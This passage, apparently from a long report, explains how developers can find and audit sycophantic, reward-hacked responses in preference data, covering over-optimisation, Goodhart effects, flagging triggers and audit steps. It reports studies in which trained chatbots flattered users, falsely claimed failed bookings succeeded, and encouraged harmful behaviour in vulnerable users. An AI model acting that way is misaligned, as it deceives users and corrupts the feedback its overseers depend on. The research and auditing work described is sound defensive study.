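To test whether this difference predicted behaviour, the researchers selected the best of N responses from a separate model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell on the others. The model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

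On most prompts, a high score was evidence for the correction. Flagging top scores alone would therefore send many good corrections to audit, so a developer would do better to find the kinds of prompt on which the reward model tends to favour agreement.

The 30% to 40% figure may overstate the problem. The instruction to support the user probably made those responses sound more confident and encouraging, and the study did not control for length or tone. Some of the prompts also left little to correct. In one template, the user suggests the right answer, and in one example, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour. Commercial developers often use larger reward models, which may behave differently.

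The researchers also traced the lean back to the votes. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the gap between the average scores of agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds that an agreeing response beats a correcting one. Averaging log-odds gives lopsided votes extra influence. Suppose agreeing responses win 55% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten and only 10% in the tenth. They win most pairs and slightly more than half of all votes, but the reward model gives correcting responses the higher average score. Counting wins is therefore a poor way to judge what the reward model has learned.

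From the same analysis, Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement just large enough to stop training from increasing it.

### Over-optimisation

Researchers had seen quality rise and then fall during training long before this analysis. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) called this pattern over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To measure it without paying for huge numbers of human votes, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised responses against only the smaller models.

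According to Lambert's course summary, the small reward model's score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With larger reward models, up to 3 billion parameters against the gold model's 6 billion, the gold score peaked later and fell more gradually. The pattern appeared in both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, though reinforcement learning moved about ten times as far from the starting model, measured by KL divergence.

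For reinforcement learning, a simple formula fits the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL, then

gain in gold score = d × (α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model and its data. The gain peaks at some distance d and disappears completely at about 2.7 times that distance.

Lambert separates over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised model scores better on new prompts, but the score no longer measures what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for response length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

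More recent work adds detail but doesn't contradict the earlier findings. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the pattern is consistent across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study found no clear law for the effect of adding preference data.

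These experiments support only part of the case for auditing. The gold model stands in for the raters, so the decline shows that reward-model scores can stop matching rater approval, but it doesn't show that raters approve of poor responses. If a response scores highly but people would not like it, a few ordinary votes will expose the problem. An audit is necessary when people mistakenly approve of a response.

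### Errors with heavy tails

Besides flattery that adds a fixed boost, occasional enormous errors can also make the highest scores misleading. Statisticians call an error heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Wealth has a heavy tail, unlike the bell curve, so if two strangers have a combined wealth of a billion dollars, one of them almost certainly has nearly all of it.

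*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applied this to reward models. If the error is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail, an extremely high score almost certainly comes from a huge error, and the response's expected quality falls back to average. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps growing with the score.

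A KL penalty doesn't prevent the heavy-tailed failure. A model can raise its average score without limit while staying close to the starting model, because the extremely overrated responses that raise the average can be rare.

This danger applies to reward-model scores but not to vote shares, which cannot exceed 100%. It also seems unlikely for the reward models tested so far. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a chat model with one open reward model and 30,000 random strings with two. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one set was ambiguous. This suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

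Light-tailed, independent errors should not produce the decline that Gao and colleagues found, so Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on quality. In their example, raters judge very good and very bad responses perfectly but make unbiased random errors, with a standard deviation of 2, on responses within 1 unit of average. Expected quality then falls from about 0.87 at an approval of 2 to 0.45 at an approval of 3, because about nine in ten responses at 3 are middling ones that raters overrated by chance.

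In this example, expected quality approaches 1 at extremely high scores, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the best of the middling responses need the least luck to score that high. The example still shows that unbiased errors can reverse the ranking.

One PRISM rater's scores for the same routine greeting varied widely. If raters are this inconsistent about forgettable responses and more reliable about very good ones, some of the highest individual scores will go to forgettable responses.

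*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines the case in which quality has a maximum and the error in the scores follows a power law, which has a heavy tail. As selection becomes stricter, the quality of the selected items first improves and then drops sharply back to the average. Under these assumptions, the paper estimates that when scores and quality have a correlation of 0.9, selecting a smaller share than the top 49% can backfire. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The paper finds only a very weak effect when errors follow a bell curve.

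*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that error is independent of quality. When both follow bell curves and quality varies more than error, higher scores still mean higher expected quality. The paper's formula implies that higher scores mean lower expected quality only if raters prefer worse responses on average across the whole scale, and no dataset in the ratings evidence came close to that. But if errors are heavy-tailed and larger for worse responses, expected quality can fall toward the lowest possible value as scores rise.

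*Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that over-optimisation comes mainly from a reward model's mistakes about the best responses, because training gives those responses exponentially more weight. A reward model that ranks excellent responses correctly can guide training well even if it ranks poor ones badly. Auditing high scores can therefore be more useful than auditing low ones, even if high scores are wrong no more often.

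## Choosing which responses to flag

Auditors can read only a small part of a preference dataset, so a developer needs a trigger, a rule that picks the responses most worth checking. The simplest triggers are based only on how much approval a response received. Better ones compare that approval with what similar responses usually get, or with separate evidence, such as a fact-check.

### What each trigger catches and misses

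| Trigger | Flags a response if | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Its score is among the highest in the dataset | Flattery that outscores almost everything | Flattery on topics where scores run low |
| Margin of victory | It beats its rival by a wide margin | Flattery paired with a blunt correction | Pairs in which both responses flatter |
| Unanimity | Every one of five or more raters picks it | An appeal that works on everyone | Flattery that one rater sees through |
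| Percentile within a prompt | The reward model ranks it above nearly all other drafts | Drafts that best-of-N would select | Prompts on which every draft flatters |
| Thumbs-up rate against the topic's baseline | Its group gets more thumbs-ups than the topic usually does | Patterns spread over many ordinary-looking responses | Groups with few ratings |
| Excess approval | Its approval is well above what its topic, length, format and correctness predict | High approval with no known explanation | Faults that raters routinely overlook |

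Raw reward-model scores are a poor way to compare responses to different prompts. Reward models learn only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 points to every response to a poetry prompt would not change how well the model fits the votes. A response may therefore score very high only because the user asked about poetry.

Ranking drafts within each prompt solves that problem, but some draft always ranks first, even when all of them are fine. A developer who draws 64 drafts per prompt and flags the top-ranked one will audit the same share of drafts on every topic. It would be better to flag the top draft only when its lead over the median draft is unusually large.

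The winning margin depends as much on the losing response as on the winning one. The flattering café response might win easily because the other response was rude. A response that wins narrowly can also have a serious fault. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) had three annotators reread pairs from HH-RLHF, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as added options. For the harmlessness pairs, the annotators often chose "both are bad", for instance when both responses gave usable advice on cheating in exams.

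Flagging responses by thumbs-up rate takes a lot of data. If the baseline for a topic is 80%, a group of responses needs about 150 ratings before a 90% rate is three standard errors above it.

### Measuring excess approval

Chatbot Arena's rankings already use most of the necessary method. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, wanted to know how far a model's rank depended on style, so they added style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

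P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m_A − m_B + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + …)))

Here m_A and m_B are the strengths of the two models, each z is a difference in style between their responses, and each g is the weight voters give that difference. The style features are length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. The formula divides the difference in length by the combined length, so the difference between responses of 500 and 520 words counts as 0.02, while the difference between responses of 20 and 40 words counts as 0.33.

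Length had by far the largest effect. Controlling for style moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also corrects for loading time.

The same idea works for single responses:

1. Average several ratings of each response, so that one generous rater doesn't decide the result.
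2. Record the topic, length and format, and whether the response passed a correctness check, such as running its code or comparing it with sources.
3. Fit a regression that predicts approval from these features.
4. Subtract the prediction from the actual approval. The remainder, called the residual, is the excess approval.
5. Flag the responses with the largest positive residuals.

Suppose the flattering café response has an average rating of 4.8 out of 5. To predict its rating, start with 3.6, the average for correct responses about business plans, add 0.3 for its length and headings, and subtract 0.5 because it fails the correctness check. The prediction is 3.4, so the residual is 1.4. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.6, that is 2.3 standard deviations, and a cut-off of 2 would flag the response. A correct response with the same format and rating would have a residual of 0.9,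 or 1.5 standard deviations, and would not be flagged.

A large residual doesn't prove that raters were wrong. An unusually clear explanation will also have one, because the regression doesn't account for clarity. Li and colleagues point out that length may correlate with real quality, for example when a longer answer shows its reasoning. Controlling for length in a ranking then takes away deserved credit. The same adjustment does less harm when choosing which responses to flag, because the developer wants to subtract approval that a response earned by being thorough.

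A more serious weakness is that the regression estimates what raters reward, which may differ from what they should reward. Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. If raters barely notice errors, the fitted penalty for failing the correctness check will be close to zero. The café response would then have a residual of 0.9, like the correct one, and nobody would audit it. A developer can avoid this by estimating the penalty from a smaller set of ratings by people with sources and plenty of time.

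The correctness check also has to catch errors reliably. When Wu and Aji had evaluators score accuracy separately from other qualities, language-model judges got better at assessing accuracy, but crowdworkers' judgments didn't improve significantly.

### Judges differ in their taste for formatting

Controlling for format keeps auditors from spending too much time on bulleted lists. How strong the controls should be depends on who or what gave the approval. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had several judges compare responses containing a format with versions that had it removed, using 200 pairs for each format. A judge with no preference would choose the formatted version 50% of the time.

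| Judge | Bold text | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% |

All five models favor bold text, but three penalize exclamation marks and two heavily penalize emojis. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove other biases, and it favors lists more than FsfairX does. Human voters in Chatbot Arena have weaker preferences. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of winning responses and 4.5% of losing ones, and lists appeared in 38.8% of winning responses and 31.7% of losing ones.

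A developer therefore has to fit the format weights separately for each source of approval. The differences also affect which flattery a trigger can catch. FsfairX would probably give a mediocre score to a gushing reply full of emojis, so a trigger based on that score could miss a reply that users loved.

Very little data can teach a reward model to prefer a format. Zhang and colleagues removed every response with a list from a dataset of about 72,000 pairs, then added roughly 500 pairs in which the preferred response differed from the rejected one only by having a list. The reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. A random audit of 1,000 pairs would have included about seven of the added ones, too few for most auditors to notice. A regression on the whole dataset would have easily revealed the pattern, because no other pairs contained lists.

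Known tastes like these can be corrected without an auditor. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with two outputs, one for format and one for everything else, and kept only the second. Its preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 54%, with no loss of accuracy on a standard test. Deleting every pair with formatted responses removed 57% of the data and produced a worse reward model.

### Why praise must stay in the residual

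Adding praise to the list of controls would remove the effect the developer is looking for, even though raters like praise much as they like bold text. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 responses flatter the user, approval of the others has a standard deviation of 1, and flattery adds 3. A regression that includes praise will estimate its effect as 3 and subtract that from the approval of the flattering responses. A cut-off at 3 standard deviations then flags about 135 responses, of which about three are flattering.

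Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, uses a version of its formula with this kind of control. It had a language model sort responses into five tones, then added tone and emoji count to the style features. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. With tone held equal, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the rankings and Claude 3.7 rose. This control makes sense if the aim is to rank models without rewarding charm, although Arena warns that positive responses may also be better. A developer who used the formula to search for flattery would discard much of the evidence by controlling for tone.

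Leaving praise out of the regression causes a smaller problem. If flattering responses tend to be long, the weight on length absorbs some of the effect of flattery, which shrinks the residuals of flattering responses. Including praise when fitting the weights, then omitting its term when calculating the prediction, fixes this. Length gets its proper weight, and the boost from praise stays in the residual. Agreement with the user should be handled the same way.

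Topic controls can hide flattery in a similar way. If nearly every response about users' poems is flattering, the approval baseline for poetry includes the effect of flattery, so no single response will stand out. The developer has to compare that baseline with approval of responses to poems whose quality is known.

### Disagreement as a trigger

Many data-cleaning methods flag responses based on disagreement, regardless of how high the approval was. Yeh and colleagues ran eight leading reward models on HH-RLHF. All eight disagreed with the crowdworker's choice in 7% of pairs, and five to seven disagreed in another 19%. The researchers then studied a sample of the 7%, concentrating on pairs where new annotators also rejected the original choice. In 64% of these, the crowdworker had clearly made a mistake. In one case, the user wanted ideas for a date other than board games, and the crowdworker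 preferred a response that suggested board games.

Disagreement among annotators was much less informative, because about 94% of it came from subjective questions or from different criteria and standards, and only 2% from mislabelling. Yeh and colleagues suggest that raters recheck their labels when every reward model contradicts them, which seems a better use of an audit than trying to settle subjective questions.

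A committee can be more useful than a single judge. In Yeh and Li's comparison of cleaning methods, removing pairs whose labels conflicted with the rankings of most of six reward models gave the highest average score on all four datasets, ahead of a single language-model judge. But those scores came from another reward model, so the comparison would have missed any fault that reward models in general score highly.

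Raters and reward models may both favor flattery, in which case there is no disagreement between them to flag. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote responses to add flattery such as "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three commercial language models, used as judges, preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. Feuer and colleagues (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, likewise found that language-model judges prioritize style over factuality and safety. A high score from a language model therefore doesn't justify skipping an audit.

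The human result also suggests that the approval trigger may miss crude flattery. If people are indifferent to such flattery, it doesn't raise their approval. But the test covered only 100 pairs, with three votes on each, and the flattery was unusually clumsy. Telling users their plan is sound could raise approval much more than complimenting their question.

### A signal from inside the model

Developers can also examine the model that wrote the response. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, define the energy of such a list as the sum of its absolute values, and the energy loss of a layer as

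energy loss = energy of the input − energy of the output

If the numbers 3, −2 and 1 enter a layer and 2, −1 and 1 come out, the energy falls from 6 to 4, a loss of 2. For a whole response, the researchers average the final layer's energy loss over all tokens in the response.

Miao and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Energy loss rose during reinforcement learning, and it rose more in responses that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking than in normal ones. They also prove that, under some assumptions, a higher energy loss lowers the upper limit on how much a response can depend on its prompt. This fits the faults they describe, such as padding and excessive caution, which look much the same whatever the user asked.

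Flattery often follows the prompt closely, so energy loss may not reveal it. GPT-4's labels could also have missed it, given how highly language-model judges rate flattery. Measuring energy loss requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a developer lacks for responses from another company's model. Miao and colleagues designed the measure as a training penalty. A developer could also use it to flag high-scoring responses that don't address the question. This would take little computation, but the developer would need to compare each response's energy loss with the starting model's on the same prompt.

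### What the user claimed and what is at stake

Much of the agreement that raters reward is warranted, so a rule that ignores whether the user's claim is valid will send many good responses to audit. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' validity labels could prevent this. A developer could leave endorsements of valid claims alone unless some other signal looks wrong, and flag endorsements of invalid or unsupported claims at a much lower level of approval. When a message contains several claims, Bhattacharjee and colleagues label it by the most serious problem among them, which would also work for flagging.

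Across 14 models in the same study, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Responses written with such a profile therefore warrant a lower threshold for flagging. The user's persuasion tactics are a less useful signal because software has trouble recognizing them. Two automated judges detected the intended tactic, such as flattery or an appeal to authority, in 76% of test messages but labeled it the main one in only 23%.

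Some responses can be checked against a log. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model on feedback from simulated users who wanted to book tickets. The booking tool failed, but the users could not see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, and the users rewarded it. Flagging any approved response that contradicts the tool's log would catch this lie without a human fact-check.

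High stakes are not a reliable sign of undeserved approval, since their effect varied between datasets, but they make a missed fault more harmful. A developer can keep the two apart by ranking flagged responses by

priority = chance of a fault × harm if missed / time needed for the audit

Suppose a response about drug doses has a 5% chance of being wrong, which would cause 100 units of harm, and a response praising a birthday poem has a 40% chance of being too kind, which would cause 1 unit. If both take equally long to check, their priorities are 5 and 0.4, so the auditor should check the response about drug doses first.

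Judging the stakes of every conversation would be expensive, even with software. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues first used a small model to discard conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and then used a larger model to grade the rest. The first step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. A developer who copied this design would lose about a tenth of the relevant cases before applying any trigger.

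### Approval concentrated in a few users

In another experiment by Williams and colleagues, simulated users discussed personal problems with a chatbot, and only 2% of them would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their background and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change.

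Average approval would hardly have changed either. If 2% of users went from approving 70% of responses to approving all of them, the overall rate would rise from 70% to 70.6%. Within that group, the rate would rise by 30 points, which any comparison with a baseline would show.

It is hard to know which group to look at. The researchers had described the vulnerable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, which probably made them easier to recognize than real people would be. Sharma and colleagues suggest some signs of vulnerability in real conversations: the user treats the assistant as an authority, becomes attached to it, depends on it for daily life, or is in a crisis. Conversations where these signs were stronger generally carried more risk of disempowerment. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, so a random audit of 1,000 would include only three or four.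 To learn how the assistant treats these users, a developer has to calculate excess approval for them separately.

### How many faults a flag finds

The value of an approval trigger depends mostly on how much flattery raises approval. Suppose again that there are 100,000 responses, and that 2,000 of them flatter users who needed correction. Approval of the other 98,000 follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and approval of the flattering responses follows the same curve shifted upward.

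If flattery adds 3 standard deviations, a cut-off at 3 flags half of the flattering responses, or 1,000. It also flags 0.135% of the others, about 130. If flattery adds only 1 standard deviation, a cut-off at 2 flags 16% of the flattering responses and 2.3% of the others. In the table, precision is the share of flagged responses that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty responses that the trigger flags.

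| Boost from flattery | Cut-off | Flagged | Flattering | Precision | Recall | Found by a random audit of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1,130 | 1,000 | 88% | 50% | 23 |
| 1 | 2 | 2,550 | 320 | 12% | 16% | 51 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 2,320 | 89 | 4% | 4% | 46 |

The last row uses the boost implied by Chatbot Arena's votes for agreeable responses. With that boost, the trigger finds about twice as many faults as a random audit and misses 96% of the flattery. With a boost of 3, it finds 44 times as many faults as a random audit.

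Good controls improve these figures. If length, format, topic and correctness explained three-quarters of the ordinary variation in approval, the standard deviation of the residuals would be half as large. A boost of 1 standard deviation would then become a boost of 2, and a cut-off at 2 standard deviations would flag about 3,230 responses, 1,000 of them flattering. Single votes are too noisy for controls to explain that much, which is another reason to average several ratings first.

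Adding a check on the user's claim helps even more. Suppose a grader judges correctly 92% of the time whether a response wrongly endorses a claim, the rate at which Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader matched human labels. Used alone on all 100,000 responses, it would flag 9,680, of which 1,840 would be flattering, a precision of 19%. With a boost of 1, the grader and the approval trigger would both flag about 470 responses, 62% of them flattering. Auditing only those responses would reduce recall to 15%. These figures assume that the grader's errors are unrelated to approval, which is optimistic because a well-written falsehood can fool both the grader and the raters.

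Flagging disagreement would be worse than the approval trigger at catching flattery. At the rate found in HH-RLHF, a rule that flags pairs where eight reward models all disagree with the rater's vote would send about 7,100 of 100,000 pairs to audit. A random sample of that size would contain about 142 pairs won by a flattering response. If the reward models also score flattery highly, they will disagree with those votes less often than with others, and the flagged pairs will contain fewer than 142. The flagged pairs would still contain many careless mistakes that the approval trigger misses, so a developer has reason to use both.

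### Dividing the audit budget

There seems to be no published test of how to divide audits among triggers, but the arithmetic supports a simple rule. A developer should set aside a fifth of the audits, and at least 500, for responses chosen at random. In the first round, the rest can be split equally among triggers for different faults, such as excess approval, contradiction by reward models, well-liked endorsements of doubtful claims, and unusual approval among vulnerable users. After each round, the developer should move audits toward the triggers that found the most harm per hour of work. Every trigger should keep a share of perhaps 5%, because one that finds nothing now may find something after the next round of training.

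An even split of 2,500 audits gives 500 to randomly chosen responses and 500 to each of the four triggers. If 2% of all responses are faulty, the random sample will contain about 10 faulty ones, enough to estimate that the true rate is between about 1% and 4%. If the 500 audits of responses flagged for excess approval find 60 faulty ones, the trigger works much better than random selection. If they find only 12, those audits would be more useful elsewhere.

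The random sample also reveals faults that no trigger is designed to catch, such as a correct refusal that users failed to reward. Moving a fifth of the 2,550 audits from flagged responses to random ones means finding about 50 fewer flattering responses out of 320 if flattery adds 1 standard deviation, and about 195 fewer out of 1,000 if it adds 3. But the developer doesn't know which case applies before the first round, and auditing only flagged responses can't show how much the trigger misses.

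A purely random sample of 500 would include only one or two conversations with severely vulnerable users. The developer can draw part of the random share from such rare groups, then give those responses less weight when estimating the overall fault rate.

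## Auditing a flagged response

An auditor can get the extra information they need from a reliable source, the assistant's answers to differently worded prompts, or reports of how things turned out.

A developer could run the audit in six steps:

1. Software gathers the whole conversation and any reference material, such as price lists or tool logs. It leaves out the approval score and the reason for the flag.
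2. An automated grader looks for claims that the response should have challenged. If it finds none, and no other automatic check has failed, the response leaves the queue.
3. A human auditor checks the facts that the answer depends on.
4. If doubt remains, the auditor removes the praise and has people rate the response again, then reruns the prompt with the user's opinion reversed.
5. Someone who did not write the prompt rates the response, if possible after learning the outcome.
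6. The auditor records a verdict.

An auditor gives each flagged response one of three verdicts. A response is sound if a user could safely rely on it and any praise is deserved. It is sound but padded with praise if the advice is reliable but the praise is undeserved. It is faulty if it would mislead the user about something that matters. The auditor can stop as soon as there is enough evidence to decide, so many audits would end at the third step.

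### Checking facts and removing praise

Auditors should work out the answer before they read the response, because a fluent argument can persuade them even when it is wrong. They also need to check what a reader would conclude, which may differ from what the response states. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a user who asks how vaccines cause autism. The response mentions various theories and calls the science complex and still debated. It never states that vaccines cause autism, but the reader is left thinking that the question is open. Omissions can also mislead, as when a reply about a café plan never mentions rent.

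To see how much of the approval depended on praise, an auditor can have a language model remove the compliments and ask people to rate both versions. But the rewrite also changes things like length and rhythm, which could affect the rating. To address this, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a model add flattery to a plain response, then rewrite the result to remove it, and compared the two rewritten versions. Starting from a flagged response, an auditor can reverse the order by having a model remove the praise and then put it back, and compare those two rewrites.

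People should do the new ratings, since language-model judges choose flattering responses far more often than people do. Reward models are also a poor substitute. The four that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose flattering versions about as often as people did overall, but their choices on individual pairs frequently differed from people's.

This check alone can't clear a response. If the café reply still calls the timetable realistic after the compliments are removed, it is as wrong as before.

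### Reversing the user's opinion

An assistant may agree with a user because the user is right, or only because the user expressed an opinion. To find out which, the auditor asks the same question in new conversations, once without the opinion and once with the opposite one.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, tested 17 models this way. They asked each model whether a common choice, such as cleaning up after a pet, was good or bad, and drew 30 answers. If at least 80% of the answers agreed, they started new conversations in which the user stated the opposite preference, and drew 30 more. The share of answers that switched sides ranged from 5% for Gemini 3 Flash to 56% for Mistral-7B. Answers switched more often on education (39%) and relationships (32%) than on health (13%) or the environment (7%).

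Reading the response alone is a poor way to detect a switch. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to detect switches from the text of a single response. Given one response that had switched and one that had not, the best classifier picked out the switched one about 70% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Two small language models without special training scored 59% and 54%. The task was harder than usual because the researchers had instructed the models writing the responses not to mention the user's preference at the start.

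Jiang and colleagues treat every switch as sycophancy, on the grounds that a stated preference adds no relevant information. That is doubtful for personal advice. If someone says they like working from home, that makes it a better choice for them. The test gives clearer results when the user's wishes can't affect the correct answer, as with the date a café will recover its costs.

Testing only one side of an opinion can also mislead. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct both sides of 25 topics. The model had a stable preference for books over movies. It agreed 90% of the time with a user who thought books were better, and disagreed about as often with a user who thought the reverse. Testing only the first user would have made this preference look like flattery. On seven other topics, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, the model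 usually agreed with both sides, and its agreement rate averaged 93%.

Opinion reversal requires repeated runs, because the same prompt can produce different answers. The auditor needs perhaps 30 runs of each version, on the model that wrote the flagged response. The result describes how the model tends to answer, so an answer that stays the same across versions may still be wrong.

### Ratings from strangers and ratings after the fact

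Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who write their own prompts reward agreement more, though nobody has tested this. A rater who didn't write the prompt would avoid that bias but knows less about the user's life. That rater may call a reply sycophantic just because it accepts the user's statement that their boss shouted at them. Auditors should accept what users say about their own lives unless something in the conversation makes it implausible.

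People can also rate advice after they learn what it led to. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared training on these later ratings, called hindsight feedback, with training on immediate ones. In its main setting, an online shop, a customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask a chatbot which of three products has it. Only the chatbot can see the full specifications.

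For training, a large language model played the customer. It compared two conversations and chose the one with better service, and the researchers trained each chatbot on 10,000 of these choices. For one chatbot, the simulated customer chose the better service right after making a decision, while for the other it first learned whether the product met the requirement. Training on immediate ratings taught the chatbot to raise false hopes. In one example, it told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

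Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people for ten shopping scenarios and randomly split the participants in each scenario evenly between the two chatbots. Participants decided whether to buy, then rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature, everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers also scored each decision. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

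| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Decision score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings hardly differed, so nobody could have used them to tell which chatbot was misleading its customers, though one extra fact was enough to tell them apart. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, these ratings also did not correlate significantly with how good the decision was.

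That fact was unusually simple, and an auditor with the product list could have found it before anyone bought a television. The experiment is therefore better evidence for telling raters the relevant facts than for waiting months to collect their ratings. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

Waiting for users to report back would also miss many false beliefs. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had acted on a false belief the assistant had validated still held it.

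A simulated outcome avoids this if the simulation does not depend on the response under audit. Liang and colleagues argue that even a simulator that makes mistakes gives the assistant no incentive to mislead, because raising the user's hopes no longer raises the rating. For the café, the simulator should receive the plan and the local rents, but not the glowing reply. Without the rents, it would probably predict success too.

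### Automating the first pass

Human auditors are too slow to run every check on every flagged response. The grader from Meta's study is a good template for the first pass because it checks whether the user was right before it assesses the agreement. It labels each claim's validity and records how open the user seems to correction and how much harm wrongly agreeing or wrongly objecting would cause. Its seven response types form a scale, shown here with possible replies to the café plan.

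| Score | Type of response | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong challenge | Four months is wrong, because the plan leaves out rent |
| 1 | Soft challenge | Four months may be hard once you add rent |
| 2 | Clarifying questions | How much rent will you pay? |
| 3 | Neutral | The date depends on your sales and costs |
| 4 | Omission | Ideas for the menu, and nothing about the date |
| 5 | Implicit validation | A spending plan that assumes a profit from month five |
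| 6 | Explicit validation | Four months is realistic |

Fixed rules combine the score with the other labels to determine whether the response agreed when it should have objected. A spending plan that takes the date for granted can therefore fail even without explicitly agreeing with the user.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the grader with people twice. It matched the human majority on 275 of 299 items, the 92% mentioned earlier, and matched the agreed judgment of five experts on 92 of 99 items (92.9%) held back from its instructions. In the larger set, the grader flagged all 131 responses that the majority considered faulty, but also wrongly flagged 24 of the 168 others, or one in seven. It matched 93% of unanimous judgments and 79% of split ones.

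The seemingly tolerable figure of one false alarm in seven comes from a set in which 44% of the responses were faulty. The table applies the same error rates to 1,000 responses with a lower share of faults.

| Share faulty | Faults caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 438 | 80 | 85% |
| 12% | 120 | 126 | 49% |
| 2% | 20 | 140 | 12.5% |

At a fault rate of 2%, seven out of eight responses the grader marks as faulty are actually sound. This precision is lower than the 19% calculated earlier for a grader that is right 92% of the time on both faulty and sound responses, because the real grader makes its errors on sound responses, which are far more common. A developer who relied on the grader's verdict alone would mostly penalize sound responses.

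The grader is much better at clearing responses. In the last row it clears 840 of the 1,000 and leaves 160 for people to read. It had no misses in 131 cases, which is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 2%, so those 840 would probably contain at most one fault of this kind.

The grader looks for unwarranted agreement, so it can miss other problems. It may overlook an invented statistic about something the user never mentioned, or clear a correct answer padded with compliments. It also needs reference information, which is often missing for questions of advice or taste. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that the grader may miss some of the same factual errors that other models miss. A developer should therefore send a sample of the cleared responses to human auditors.

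### Fatigue, strain and expectation

Auditors also make mistakes, and some get worse during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows crowdworkers who each labelled 200 images, with ten attention checks mixed in. One worker was nearly perfect for about the first 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. The researchers chose this person as an extreme case, so the example doesn't show how often this happens. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators gave the same label several times in a row more often as the work went on, though the pattern was clear for only two of them. Long runs became common in the same batches where agreement between annotators fell most steeply.

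A developer can watch for long runs of "sound" verdicts from an auditor, but even attentive auditors will produce runs when faults are rare. If 88% of responses are sound, an attentive auditor's runs of "sound" verdicts will average about eight. A better test is to place responses with known faults throughout the session, including near the end.

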